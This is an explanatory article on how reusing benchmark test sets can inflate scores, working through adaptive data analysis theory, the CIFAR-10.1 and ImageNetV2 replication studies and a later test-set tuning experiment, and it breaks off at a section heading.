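# Fresh test sets as evidence on overfitting to reused benchmarks

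## How reusing a test set can inflate scores, and what a fresh one can show

A machine learning benchmark is a task with a fixed set of test items whose correct answers are already known, such as photographs to label or arithmetic problems to solve. Researchers score a model by the share of items it gets right and compare that score with those other groups have published. They often use the same items for years. The 2012 test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, holds 50,000 images. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) note that hundreds of published results rely on this test set, probably with thousands of further trials behind them. It is a reused test set, meaning that researchers score many models on it in turn and use the earlier scores to guide later models.

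That habit can raise scores without making models better at the task, because researchers keep whatever does well on one particular set of items. This inflation is called adaptive overfitting. To measure it, several groups have built a second test set for an old benchmark by the same procedure. Nobody had used this fresh replicate to select any of the models under study. A model whose old score was partly due to selection should do worse on the new items. It may also do worse for other reasons, and much of the difficulty is in telling the causes apart.

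### Training, validation and test data

Researchers normally divide the available data into three parts. A learning algorithm fits the model to the training set. The researchers then try variants of the model, with different settings or architectures, and choose between them by comparing their scores on the validation set, which is kept for this purpose. Finally, they use the test set to estimate how accurate the chosen model is on the population, meaning all the possible items from which the test set was sampled.

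Ordinary overfitting is a flaw in the model, and an untouched test set reveals it. A model that has memorised its training examples might get 99% of them right but only 80% of new items, and its test score will be close to 80%. Adaptive overfitting makes the test score itself too high, so the model might score 85% on the test set while still getting only 80% of new items right.

If a model existed before anyone drew the test set, its score is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the population. The score may be too high or too low depending on which items were drawn, but its average over all possible draws equals that accuracy. Now suppose two models have the same population accuracy, but one scores half a point higher on this test set by luck. A researcher who compares their scores will keep the lucky one, and the published score will include the extra half point, which disappears on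 new items. If researchers repeatedly build on the latest winner, these lucky gains can accumulate.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that a test set can never again be a true one once the modeller has received information from it. It recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each to a validation set after a round of use. Few benchmarks have worked that way. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* recalls that researchers were taught in statistics to keep the test set locked away, but reused it instead.

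### How much luck can accumulate: 10,000 yes/no items

Suppose the test set consists of 10,000 yes/no items drawn at random, and 1,000 models exist before the draw. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one model's score strays from its population accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$; the union bound says that the chance of at least one such failure among $k$ models is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, put the two together for a test set of $n$ items:

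$$\Pr[\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon] \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40{,}000}{20{,}000}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{10.6}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.023$$

So with 95% confidence, all 1,000 scores, including the highest, lie within about 2.3 percentage points of the models' true accuracies. Picking the top-scoring model does inflate its score. If all 1,000 models were guessing, the best would score about 51.6% instead of 50%. But this inflation stays within the bound, which grows slowly as models are added. A million fixed models would widen it to 3.0 points.

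The calculation assumes that the models existed before the test set. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that easily violates this condition, even though the analyst knows nothing about the task and never looks at a test item. A slight variant of the attack works as follows.

1. The analyst submits 1,000 random labelings, each of which answers every item by the toss of a coin. The scores cluster around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/10{,}000} = 0.005$, or half a point.
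2. Every labeling that scored under 50% gets flipped, yes for no. A labeling with 49.6% becomes one with 50.4%, and there is no need to resubmit it. A normally distributed quantity lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so after the flipping the labelings average 50 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 50.4%.
3. For each item the analyst takes the majority answer of the 1,000 labelings. Each vote is right with probability 0.504, so the expected number of right votes is 504, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000}/2 \approx 15.8$. The majority is right when this number exceeds 500. That threshold lies 4/15.8 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, which makes the probability of a right answer about 0.60.

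The final labeling therefore scores about 60% on the 10,000 items in the reused test set. It scores 50% on fresh data, because the thousand small chance gains applied only to the original items and coin tosses for new items are unrelated to their answers.

Blum and Hardt's original attack discards the labelings that score below 50% instead of flipping them. That leaves about 500 votes, and the same arithmetic gives roughly 57%. In their lecture slides *Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith and Ullman (2025) weight each vote by how far its score is from 50%, so that a labeling below 50% counts against its own answers. Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack on a mock competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which were used for the public leaderboard. The final submission's leaderboard score was heavily biased, and the submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding the published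 scores to five decimal places, as the competition platform Kaggle did, made no difference. The attack still works with errors of up to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in each score, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items.

The attack needs only one adaptive step. The 1,000 submissions do not depend on one another, and only the final vote uses the scores, as Feldman and colleagues point out. They add that the resulting classifier resembles the output of boosting and other common ways of combining models, so the procedure is less unusual than the coin tossing suggests. An analyst who pools the models that did well on the test set is doing something similar, although those models also carry genuine information.

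### What the worst-case theory says

In general, the error for $k$ fixed models grows like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, and the inflation that an adaptive analyst can produce grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The table gives the number of test items needed to hold the error at 2.3 points, found by solving the two calculations above for $n$.

| Models scored | All fixed in advance | Majority-vote attack |
|---|---|---|
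| 1,000 | 10,000 items | about 190,000 items |
| 1,000,000 | about 16,500 items | about 190 million items |

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began the study of this problem, called adaptive data analysis, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They consider an analyst who asks a series of questions about population averages, such as a model's accuracy, and who may base each question on earlier answers. If the analyst receives plain sample averages, the amount of data needed for reliable answers grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of questions. It grows only with the logarithm of that number when the questions are fixed beforehand.

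Dwork and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by adding a little random noise to each answer. They use methods from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without exposing any individual record. The noise obscures the small deviations that an attack exploits, and the data requirement drops to roughly the square root of the number of questions. In Smith and Ullman's example of 100 classifiers and 1,000 items, exact scores allow an overestimate of about 10 points and noisy scores about 6. A second method from Dwork and colleagues lowers the requirement to nearly the logarithm of the number of questions, but its running time is exponential in the dimension of the data.

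*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proves that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer on the order of $n^2$ adaptively chosen questions from $n$ samples, so no fast method can do much better than the square root. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. It also requires the data to have enough dimensions that the number of possible items grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. When the dimension is itself of order $n^2$, the limit holds even for a method with unlimited computing power.

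These theorems concern a worst-case analyst. In Steinke and Ullman's proof, the analyst knows the population, uses the answers to work out which items are in the sample, and then asks a question on which that sample is unrepresentative. Nobody develops image classifiers this way. The proof also requires an accurate answer to every question, which a leaderboard doesn't need. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's rule, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. So the theory removes the guarantee that statisticians would like a reused test set to have, but it does not predict how large the inflation will be in ordinary research, which has to be measured. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, call the mismatch between these warnings and the mostly reassuring evidence the adaptivity paradox.

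### Splitting a drop in accuracy into three parts

A measurement with a fresh replicate produces two numbers for each model, an old score and a new one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between them into three terms. Write $A$ for accuracy, $S$ for the reused test set and $D$ for its population, and $S'$ and $D'$ for the fresh replicate and the population that it samples. Then

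$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The convention throughout is accuracy, with the old score first. A positive total means that the model did worse on the new items, and a positive adaptivity gap means that the reused test set flatters it. (Recht and colleagues write the sum in error rates, which turns every sign around. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also work with losses but subtract in the other order, so their adaptivity gap is positive when the score is inflated.)

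The distribution gap arises because nobody can repeat a data collection exactly. Different people label the items, instructions leave room for judgement, and the new set may end up slightly harder than the old one without anyone intending it. Suppose a model scores 90% on the reused test set and 85.5% on the replicate. At least two explanations fit these scores. The model's population accuracy could be 88% on the old source and 85% on the new one, in which case the 4.5-point drop consists of 2 points of adaptivity gap, 3 of distribution gap and −0.5 of sampling error. Or the old score could match the model's population accuracy on the old source, and the whole drop could come from the new source being 4.5 points harder.

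Only the sampling error can be calculated. For a replicate test set of 10,000 items, Recht and colleagues put the 95% interval at no more than ±1 point and the 99.99% interval at no more than ±2, so sampling error cannot explain a ten-point drop. The reused test set is also a finite sample, and the first term, the adaptivity gap, includes its chance error. A model that nobody tuned on the test set might therefore still show an adaptivity gap of half a point.

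Contamination, the presence of test items or near copies of them in a model's training data, also adds to the first term. It is a common complaint about language models, which learn from huge amounts of scraped text. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) looks for it by building replicates of existing benchmarks after the fact and comparing a model's scores on the original and the replicate. A gap caused by contamination looks just like one caused by adaptive overfitting, because in both cases the model does better on the old items than on the population.

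However, contamination requires only access to the test items, so a model can have memorised a benchmark on which nobody has scored it before. Adaptive overfitting depends on the scores instead, which is how the coin-tossing analyst gained ten points without reading a question. Allouah and Duchi stress that reuse can bias even a hidden test set that never leaked into training data. Keeping the test items secret therefore protects against contamination but does not prevent adaptive overfitting.

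### What adaptive overfitting would look like

We can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap using just one model. Recht and colleagues make more progress by scoring many models from different years. They rely on what they call a natural assumption, that later models result from more rounds of tuning on the same test set and so should have more inflated scores than earlier ones.

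Suppose four successive models score 80, 85, 90 and 95% on the reused test set, with adaptivity gaps of 0, 2, 4 and 6 points. If the fresh test set otherwise matches the old one, the models score 80, 83, 86 and 89% on it. Each five-point gain on the old set corresponds to a three-point gain on the new one, a pattern researchers call diminishing returns. On a plot of new accuracy (vertical) against old accuracy (horizontal), the models fall on a line with a slope of 0.6 instead of 1. In an extreme case, the line goes flat. Roelofs and colleagues describe such a plateau, where later entries keep improving on the old set but stop improving on the new one.

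A fresh test set can also change rankings. A heavily tuned model that scores 90.5% on the reused set, with two points of inflation, would fall behind an untuned model with an uninflated 90%. Small changes in rank are weak evidence of overfitting, though, because each score may be uncertain by up to a point, and models with similar scores will sometimes swap ranks by chance.

The slope also needs careful interpretation, because the distribution gap can change it. If every model makes one and a half times as many errors on the new source, models with uninflated scores of 80% and 90% would get 70% and 85%, a slope of 1.5. If two points of the second model's 90% were inflation, its population accuracy would be 88%. It would then get 82% on the replicate, and the slope would be 1.2. A slope below 1 is a warning sign, but a slope above 1, which Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet, does not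 by itself show that the adaptivity gap is zero. It does make a large and growing gap hard to believe, because the change in difficulty would have to outweigh it.

One form of adaptive overfitting would not show up in any of these signs. If reuse has inflated every model's score by the same three points, the four models above get 77, 82, 87 and 92% on the replicate. Their order is unchanged and the slope is 1, meaning that each gain on the old items comes with an equal gain on the new ones. A replicate that was three points harder for every model would produce the same results without any overfitting. Recht and colleagues concede that their experiment cannot rule out equal inflation. It is plausible, because models that copy one another's settings could share whatever luck went into choosing them. Equal inflation does not affect which model scores higher, but it matters to anyone who uses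 the score to predict how often a model will be right.

To detect overfitting from reuse, a benchmark's creators can collect one large pool of items, split it at random so that both halves come from the same distribution, and keep one half hidden for years. Any drop in score from the public half to the hidden half, beyond sampling error, must then come from what happened to the public half. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden half for ImageNet or for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, so they had to go back to the original image sources and collect new test sets.

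## CIFAR-10.1: a new test set for small-image classification

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Its creators published it in 2009 and reserved 10,000 images for testing. Experiments on it take little compute, and by 2017 it was the second most common dataset at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Recht and colleagues therefore thought that researchers had probably tuned more models on its test set than on ImageNet's. This makes CIFAR-10 a good dataset for checking whether years of reuse inflate scores.

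In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, and scored 30 models on it. Their 2019 paper reports results for 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and repeats the experiment for ImageNet.

### Rebuilding the test set

The CIFAR-10 images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 noun keywords. The most common keyword in CIFAR-10's airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of ordinary airliners would have been a different test. Recht and colleagues looked up the keyword for each CIFAR-10 image by finding its exact copy in Tiny Images. They took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and collected new images in the same proportions.

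For the original CIFAR-10, paid students selected images and researchers checked their choices. Two of the authors repeated this process for CIFAR-10.1. One took the student's role, looking through the CIFAR-10 images for a keyword and then picking new ones from the remaining Tiny Images, following the original instruction sheet. This gave about 9,000 candidates. The other took the researcher's role and removed images that were unclear or broke the instructions. They then sampled the final set from the remainder and removed near copies of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete, so no model could influence which images were included.

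They aimed for only 2,000 images because some keywords had few good pictures left, and a larger set might have forced them to include doubtful ones. With 2,000 images, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 90% runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. The dataset's repository, *CIFAR-10.1*, offers two versions. The main results use the first, which has 2,021 images and slightly too few images of ships. The second has exactly 200 images per class, and the repository recommends it for later work. Scores on the two versions differ little.

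### Lower scores in nearly the same order

All 34 models did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points. The table gives six of them, from the best to the worst. The last column shows each model's error rate on the new set divided by its error rate on the old one.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Rank, old → new | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 | 2.8 |
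| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 6 → 5 | 2.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 → 14 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 → 24 | 2.3 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 30 → 30 | 2.0 |
| Random features | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 → 34 | 1.9 |

A straight line describes the relationship well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7\%$$

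The 95% interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, whereas diminishing returns would have produced a slope below 1. The top four and bottom five models kept their ranks, and no model moved more than four places. The biggest fall, from 12th to 16th, was among models whose old scores were within a point of one another.

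Some gains were much larger on the new test set than on the old one. Adding Cutout, which blanks out patches of the training images, to one Shake-Shake network raised its score by 0.12 points on the old set and by about 1.5 points on the new one.

The better models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but their error rates rose more in proportion. The best models' error rates nearly tripled, while the weakest model's roughly doubled.

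*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the comparison with 1,060 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. When accuracies were plotted on a probit scale, which stretches differences close to 0% and 100%, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation in the CIFAR-10.1 scores and 99.7% for CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set. The old methods lay on the same line as the neural networks. This is further evidence against large differences in inflation, since researchers have presumably spent much less effort tuning nearest neighbours for CIFAR-10. If only the popular networks had inflated scores, those networks should have fallen below the line.

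### Explanations tested for the drop

Widely used networks lost about eight points, far more than sampling error can explain. Recht and colleagues went through several other candidates.

One was contamination. Some CIFAR-10 test images are near copies of training images, and models get almost all of these right. Recht and colleagues counted about 800, or 8% of the test set. If a model scores 93% overall and 100% on the near copies, its accuracy $a$ on the other images satisfies

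$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 1, \qquad a \approx 0.924$$

So the near copies add only about 0.6 points. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found duplicates for 3.25% of the test images. They replaced those test images with new pictures from Tiny Images and retrained six networks. The average error rate rose by 0.41 points, and two networks that had been almost tied swapped ranks.

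The networks' hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training, might also have suited only the old images. Recht and colleagues tried a grid of 175 combinations for one VGG network, a standard design. The best combination raised its accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8%. This gain probably overstates the benefit of tuning, because they chose the best combination by its score on the new set.

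Recht and colleagues also added half of the new images to the training data and tested the same network on the other half. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% with one random split and to 85.4% with another. These small gains are weak evidence that the old and new images are alike, since the additions made up only 2% of the training data. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, the network may have been unable to learn the difference. However, networks they trained specifically to tell old images from new ones were correct at most 53.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

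Cross-validation on three networks divided the 50,000 training images into five parts. Each network was tested on one part at a time, after training on the other four parts plus the original test images. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, compared with 93.6% on the original test set. The strongest of the three scored between 97.2% and 97.4%, compared with 97.1%. The original test images are therefore not unusually easy compared with the rest of CIFAR-10.

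I read this result as evidence against adaptive overfitting too.

The settings researchers chose did no worse on 10,000 other images from the same collection than on the 10,000 test images. They should have done worse if they had just happened to suit the test images.

Finally, Recht and colleagues checked whether the new images were harder for people. They took roughly the hardest 5% of each set, judged by how many models got an image right, and asked nine graduate students to label them without knowing which set an image came from. Four students did better on the old images and five on the new ones, and the average score was 0.8 points higher on the new images. The experiment used only 115 new images, so each student's score on them is uncertain by about eight points, and Recht and colleagues call the study preliminary.

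That leaves the distribution gap as their main explanation. They suspect it comes from small differences in how people selected the images, a hypothesis they examine more directly in the ImageNet half of the 2019 paper. For CIFAR-10, the support for this explanation comes largely from ruling out others, and they could not identify what made the new images harder for the models.

### Could every score be inflated by the same amount?

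The slope and the ranking do not rule out that all the old scores were inflated equally. Extended to a perfect old score, the fitted line predicts only 96.3% on the new set, which such inflation could explain. If every old score was 2.2 points too high and every model makes 1.69 times as many errors on the new images, a model with a perfect old score would have a true error rate of 2.2% on the old population and 2.2 × 1.69 ≈ 3.7% on the new one, as the line predicts. The same assumptions reproduce the rest of the line.

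Other assumptions fit just as well. A few of the new images may be hard for every model, or the true relationship may curve near 100%. The cross-validation results make a two-point inflation unlikely for the three networks concerned, but a proper test needs new data from exactly the same distribution as the old.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, created such data by repeatedly splitting existing datasets, including CIFAR-10, at random. They then measured how much scores rise when researchers choose hyperparameters on the test set.

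1. They pooled all 60,000 images and drew a training set of 60,000 with replacement. Such a draw misses about 37% of the images, which they divided at random into a validation set and a test set of about 11,040 each.
2. They picked 30 hyperparameter settings at random and trained a network with each.
3. They scored all 30 networks on both sets, and noted which did best on the validation set and which did best on the test set.
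4. They subtracted the test score of the validation-tuned network from that of the test-tuned network.

The experiment trained 36,000 models, with 30 runs of 30 networks for each of eight architectures on five benchmarks. The difference in step 4 can't be negative, because the test-tuned network is the one with the highest test score of the 30. The average difference is a good estimate of the adaptivity gap, because the validation and test sets are interchangeable, so neither way of choosing finds better networks on average, and choosing by validation score doesn't inflate the chosen network's test score.

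The other benchmarks were MNIST-1D (a simplified digit-recognition task) and three small language tasks. In RTE, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Benchmark | Test items per run | Average inflation, by architecture (points) | Changes in ranking if all models are test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
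| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | none |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | none |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | one neighbouring pair |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | one neighbouring pair |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | none |

Much of the variation comes from the size of the test sets. The standard error is about 2 points for a score of 70% on 509 items, but only about 0.2 points for a score of 94% on 11,040 items, so chance can inflate a selected score far less on the larger set. On CIFAR-10, the two ways of choosing also led to the same network in nearly half of the runs.

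Within each benchmark, the inflation was almost the same for every architecture. When Fregonara and colleagues plotted test-tuned against validation-tuned accuracy, the slopes ranged from 0.91 to 1.02. A fresh replicate can't detect inflation this uniform, but on CIFAR-10 it amounts to about a tenth of a percentage point.

They also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1. The validation-tuned networks averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, so the small advantage of test-tuning did not carry over. Choosing networks by their CIFAR-10.1 scores gave 86.55%, close to the half-point gain that Recht and colleagues got from their grid.

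These figures also help to explain the original drop. The validation-tuned networks averaged 93.9% on CIFAR-10 test images that were not used to choose their hyperparameters, but still lost nearly eight points on CIFAR-10.1. Years of benchmarking did influence which architectures were available, but five sixths of the image pool came from CIFAR-10's original training set, so luck on the original test images can explain little of the loss.

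### Why a mixed comparison is unfair

The rankings held because every model received a similar boost. If only one model is test-tuned, selecting for lucky test results raises its score but not its rivals'. On RTE, for example, the language model BERT scored 67.9% and ranked fifth of eight when all the models were validation-tuned. Test-tuning only BERT raised its score to 69.6%, above ALBERT's 68.4% and XLNet's 68.5%. When those two were also test-tuned, they scored 70.0% and 70.5%, and BERT was fifth again.

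Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 models would overtake at least one rival in this way. Only one of the 18 is a CIFAR-10 model, because the CIFAR-10 architectures are too far apart in accuracy for such small boosts to change their order. As Fregonara and colleagues point out, their stable ranking is therefore weak evidence about test-tuning. The other four benchmarks provide better evidence.

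Several well-known projects, including the original BERT, chose settings on the same data they used to report results. This puts a new model at a disadvantage if it is tuned properly on separate validation data. Fregonara and colleagues don't recommend tuning on test data, but they want researchers who do it to say so, so that others can compare models tuned in the same way.

### Why 30 random trials are a weak search

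In these experiments, Fregonara and colleagues drew all 30 settings at random and used the test set only to pick the best one, so the scores did not influence which settings were tried. This is close to the case of models fixed in advance, where the inflation of the best score grows very slowly with the number of trials. If the settings were equally good and their chance errors independent, the best score out of 30 would exceed the true accuracy by about 2.0 standard errors on average. With 1,000 settings, the excess would be about 3.2 standard errors, only about 60% more.

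Networks trained directly on the CIFAR-10 test images reached 100% accuracy, and random search closed only 1.2% to 2.4% of the distance to that score. Fregonara and colleagues repeated one MNIST-1D experiment with 100 trials and again found a small gap, but they also enlarged the test set from 736 to 10,000 items, which reduces inflation by itself. Researchers who tune by hand use earlier scores to choose what to try next, as do automatic methods such as Bayesian optimisation. Fregonara and colleagues expect that such searches could produce larger gaps, but they did not test any.

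## ImageNetV2: a new test set and the dispute over its accuracy drop

The 50,000 ImageNet images on which most papers report scores are officially a validation set. The organisers of the ImageNet competition also collected 100,000 test images, but never released the labels and limited how often a team could submit predictions. Researchers could use the validation images without limit, and many used them both to tune models and to report results. Recht and colleagues therefore rebuilt the validation set as ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 images, ten for each of the 1,000 classes.

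As with CIFAR-10.1, every model did worse on the new images. This time, other researchers traced much of the drop to one step in how Recht and colleagues picked the images.

### Flickr searches and selection frequency

Almost all the original validation images came from Flickr, so Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for the name of each class and its synonyms. They took photos from the year after July 2012, when the original collection ended, and added a second year for classes with too few good pictures. Photos from the original period would have avoided any change in what people photograph, but ImageNet might already have taken the best ones. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might use a model trained on ImageNet and so favour images that such models recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

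Many candidate images had little to do with their class, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, sorted them, as in the original project. Each worker saw the definition of a class and a grid of 48 images, and ticked the images that contained such an object. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who ticked it, so eight ticks out of ten gives 0.8. Recht and colleagues mixed original validation images into the grids, which let them measure selection frequencies for original and candidate images with the same workers.

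They then sorted each class's original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew new images in the same proportions. A class with half of its original images in the top band would get five of its ten new images from that band. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals.

Finally, the ImageNetV2 researchers looked through every image themselves and replaced bad ones, which took 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. This review raised the accuracy of one standard network by about four points, so it can't have caused the drop.

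### A drop that depends on the selection rule

Recht and colleagues scored 67 models, and the neural networks among them lost between roughly 10 and 14 points (Recht and colleagues give the range as 11 to 14). The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On the more lenient top-5 measure, which gives a model five guesses per image, it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress on the benchmark. A straight line again describes the relationship:

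$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19, well below the 1.69 for CIFAR-10 but above 1. The ranking hardly changed. The top four models, whose old scores were within half a point of one another, changed order among themselves, and none of the top 30 moved more than three places.

Recht and colleagues also drew two easier versions of the test set from the same pool of candidates. The table shows how the average score on each version differs from the average on the original images.

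| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | same distribution of selection frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | the ten highest selection frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

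MatchedFrequency is the main version and the one people usually mean by ImageNetV2. All three versions contain correctly labelled Flickr photos that most workers accepted, yet the selection rule alone moves the average score by 14 points. The gap between the best network and the weakest one designed after AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner, is about the same size, excluding a few small networks built to match AlexNet.

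Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, found another large effect of how images are selected. They recreated ImageNet by searching only the captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images. Images within a class were much less alike than in ImageNet, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new images.

If selection frequency measures how easy an image is, MatchedFrequency should be slightly easier than the original set, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. But interpolating between the other two versions in the table suggests that the new images would need an average of about 0.90 for models to do as well on them as on the original ones.

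### A model of difficulty and skill

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a harder test set could preserve the ranking and produce a straight line. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, which is normally distributed across a test set with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each classifier has a skill $s$ and gets an image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

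To find the classifier's accuracy $\alpha$ on the whole test set, let $Z$ be a standard normal variable that is independent of $\tau$. Then $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that $Z \le s-\tau$, or equivalently that $Z+\tau \le s$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so

$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right), \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\alpha) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

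The quantity $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the accuracy on the probit scale, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. It is a linear function of skill. Writing this equation for an old test set (1) and a new one (2) and eliminating $s$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_2) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_1) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

So classifiers of every skill level lie on the same straight line. For example, suppose the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 on both sets, but a mean of 0 on the old set and 0.5 on the new one.

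| Skill | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Old, probit | New, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 14.0 | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| 0.8 | 71.4% | 58.4% | 13.0 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 1.4 | 83.9% | 73.8% | 10.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Every classifier loses 0.35 on the probit scale, so the slope there is exactly 1. In percentages, the slope from the weakest classifier to the strongest is 32.2/28.3 ≈ 1.14, because the same shift lowers accuracy by more points near 50% than near 84%. A test set that is harder by the same probit amount for every classifier therefore produces nearly the slope that Recht and colleagues found.

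Real models follow the same pattern. The last row of the next table is a method from before neural networks took over.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old, probit | New, probit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.36 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.78 | 0.44 | −0.34 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.16 | −0.15 | −0.31 |
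| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | −0.38 | −0.70 | −0.32 |

The line in percentages predicts an accuracy of 18.8% for Fisher vectors on the new set, which is five points too low. On the probit scale, however, the shift is nearly the same for all five models.

Recht and colleagues warn against taking their model as the true explanation, and a good fit does not confirm it. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive an approximate line from the different assumption that strong models correctly classify nearly every image that weaker ones do. In every pair of ImageNet models they checked, the weaker one was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of the images, and in most pairs on fewer than 5%. If the new test set doesn't change the frequency of these patterns of right and wrong answers too much, the accuracies of any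 three models must lie close to a line. A line with one bend fits the ImageNetV2 scores almost as well as the probit line does.

### Why a slope above 1 can hide some overfitting

Recht and colleagues again take the slope as evidence against adaptive overfitting. It is good evidence against severe overfitting. PNASNet leads AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old test set and by 28.2 on the new one, so its improvement over AlexNet is real.

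It is weaker against mild overfitting, because in the example above the slope without any overfitting is 1.14. If researchers had inflated the old score of the middle classifier by one point and that of the strongest by two, the slope would be 32.2/30.3 ≈ 1.06, which still looks like the opposite of diminishing returns. They would have had to inflate the strongest classifier's score by 3.9 points to bring the slope down to 1.

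The probit scale gives a more sensitive test, because a uniformly harder test set has a slope of 1 there. In the example, two points of inflation would lower the slope to 0.91. For the real models, the slope from Fisher vectors to PNASNet is about 0.97. If PNASNet's true shift were −0.32, the same as for Fisher vectors, its new score would correspond to 81.8% on the old population, 1.1 points below its published score.

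That point could be adaptive overfitting. But the slope is also 0.97 without any inflation if difficulty varies more among the new images, with a standard deviation of 1.06 instead of 1. Sampling error alone makes each shift uncertain by about 0.03. The scores are consistent with each of these explanations, so the next step was to find out why the new images were harder.

### How noisy selection frequencies made the new images harder

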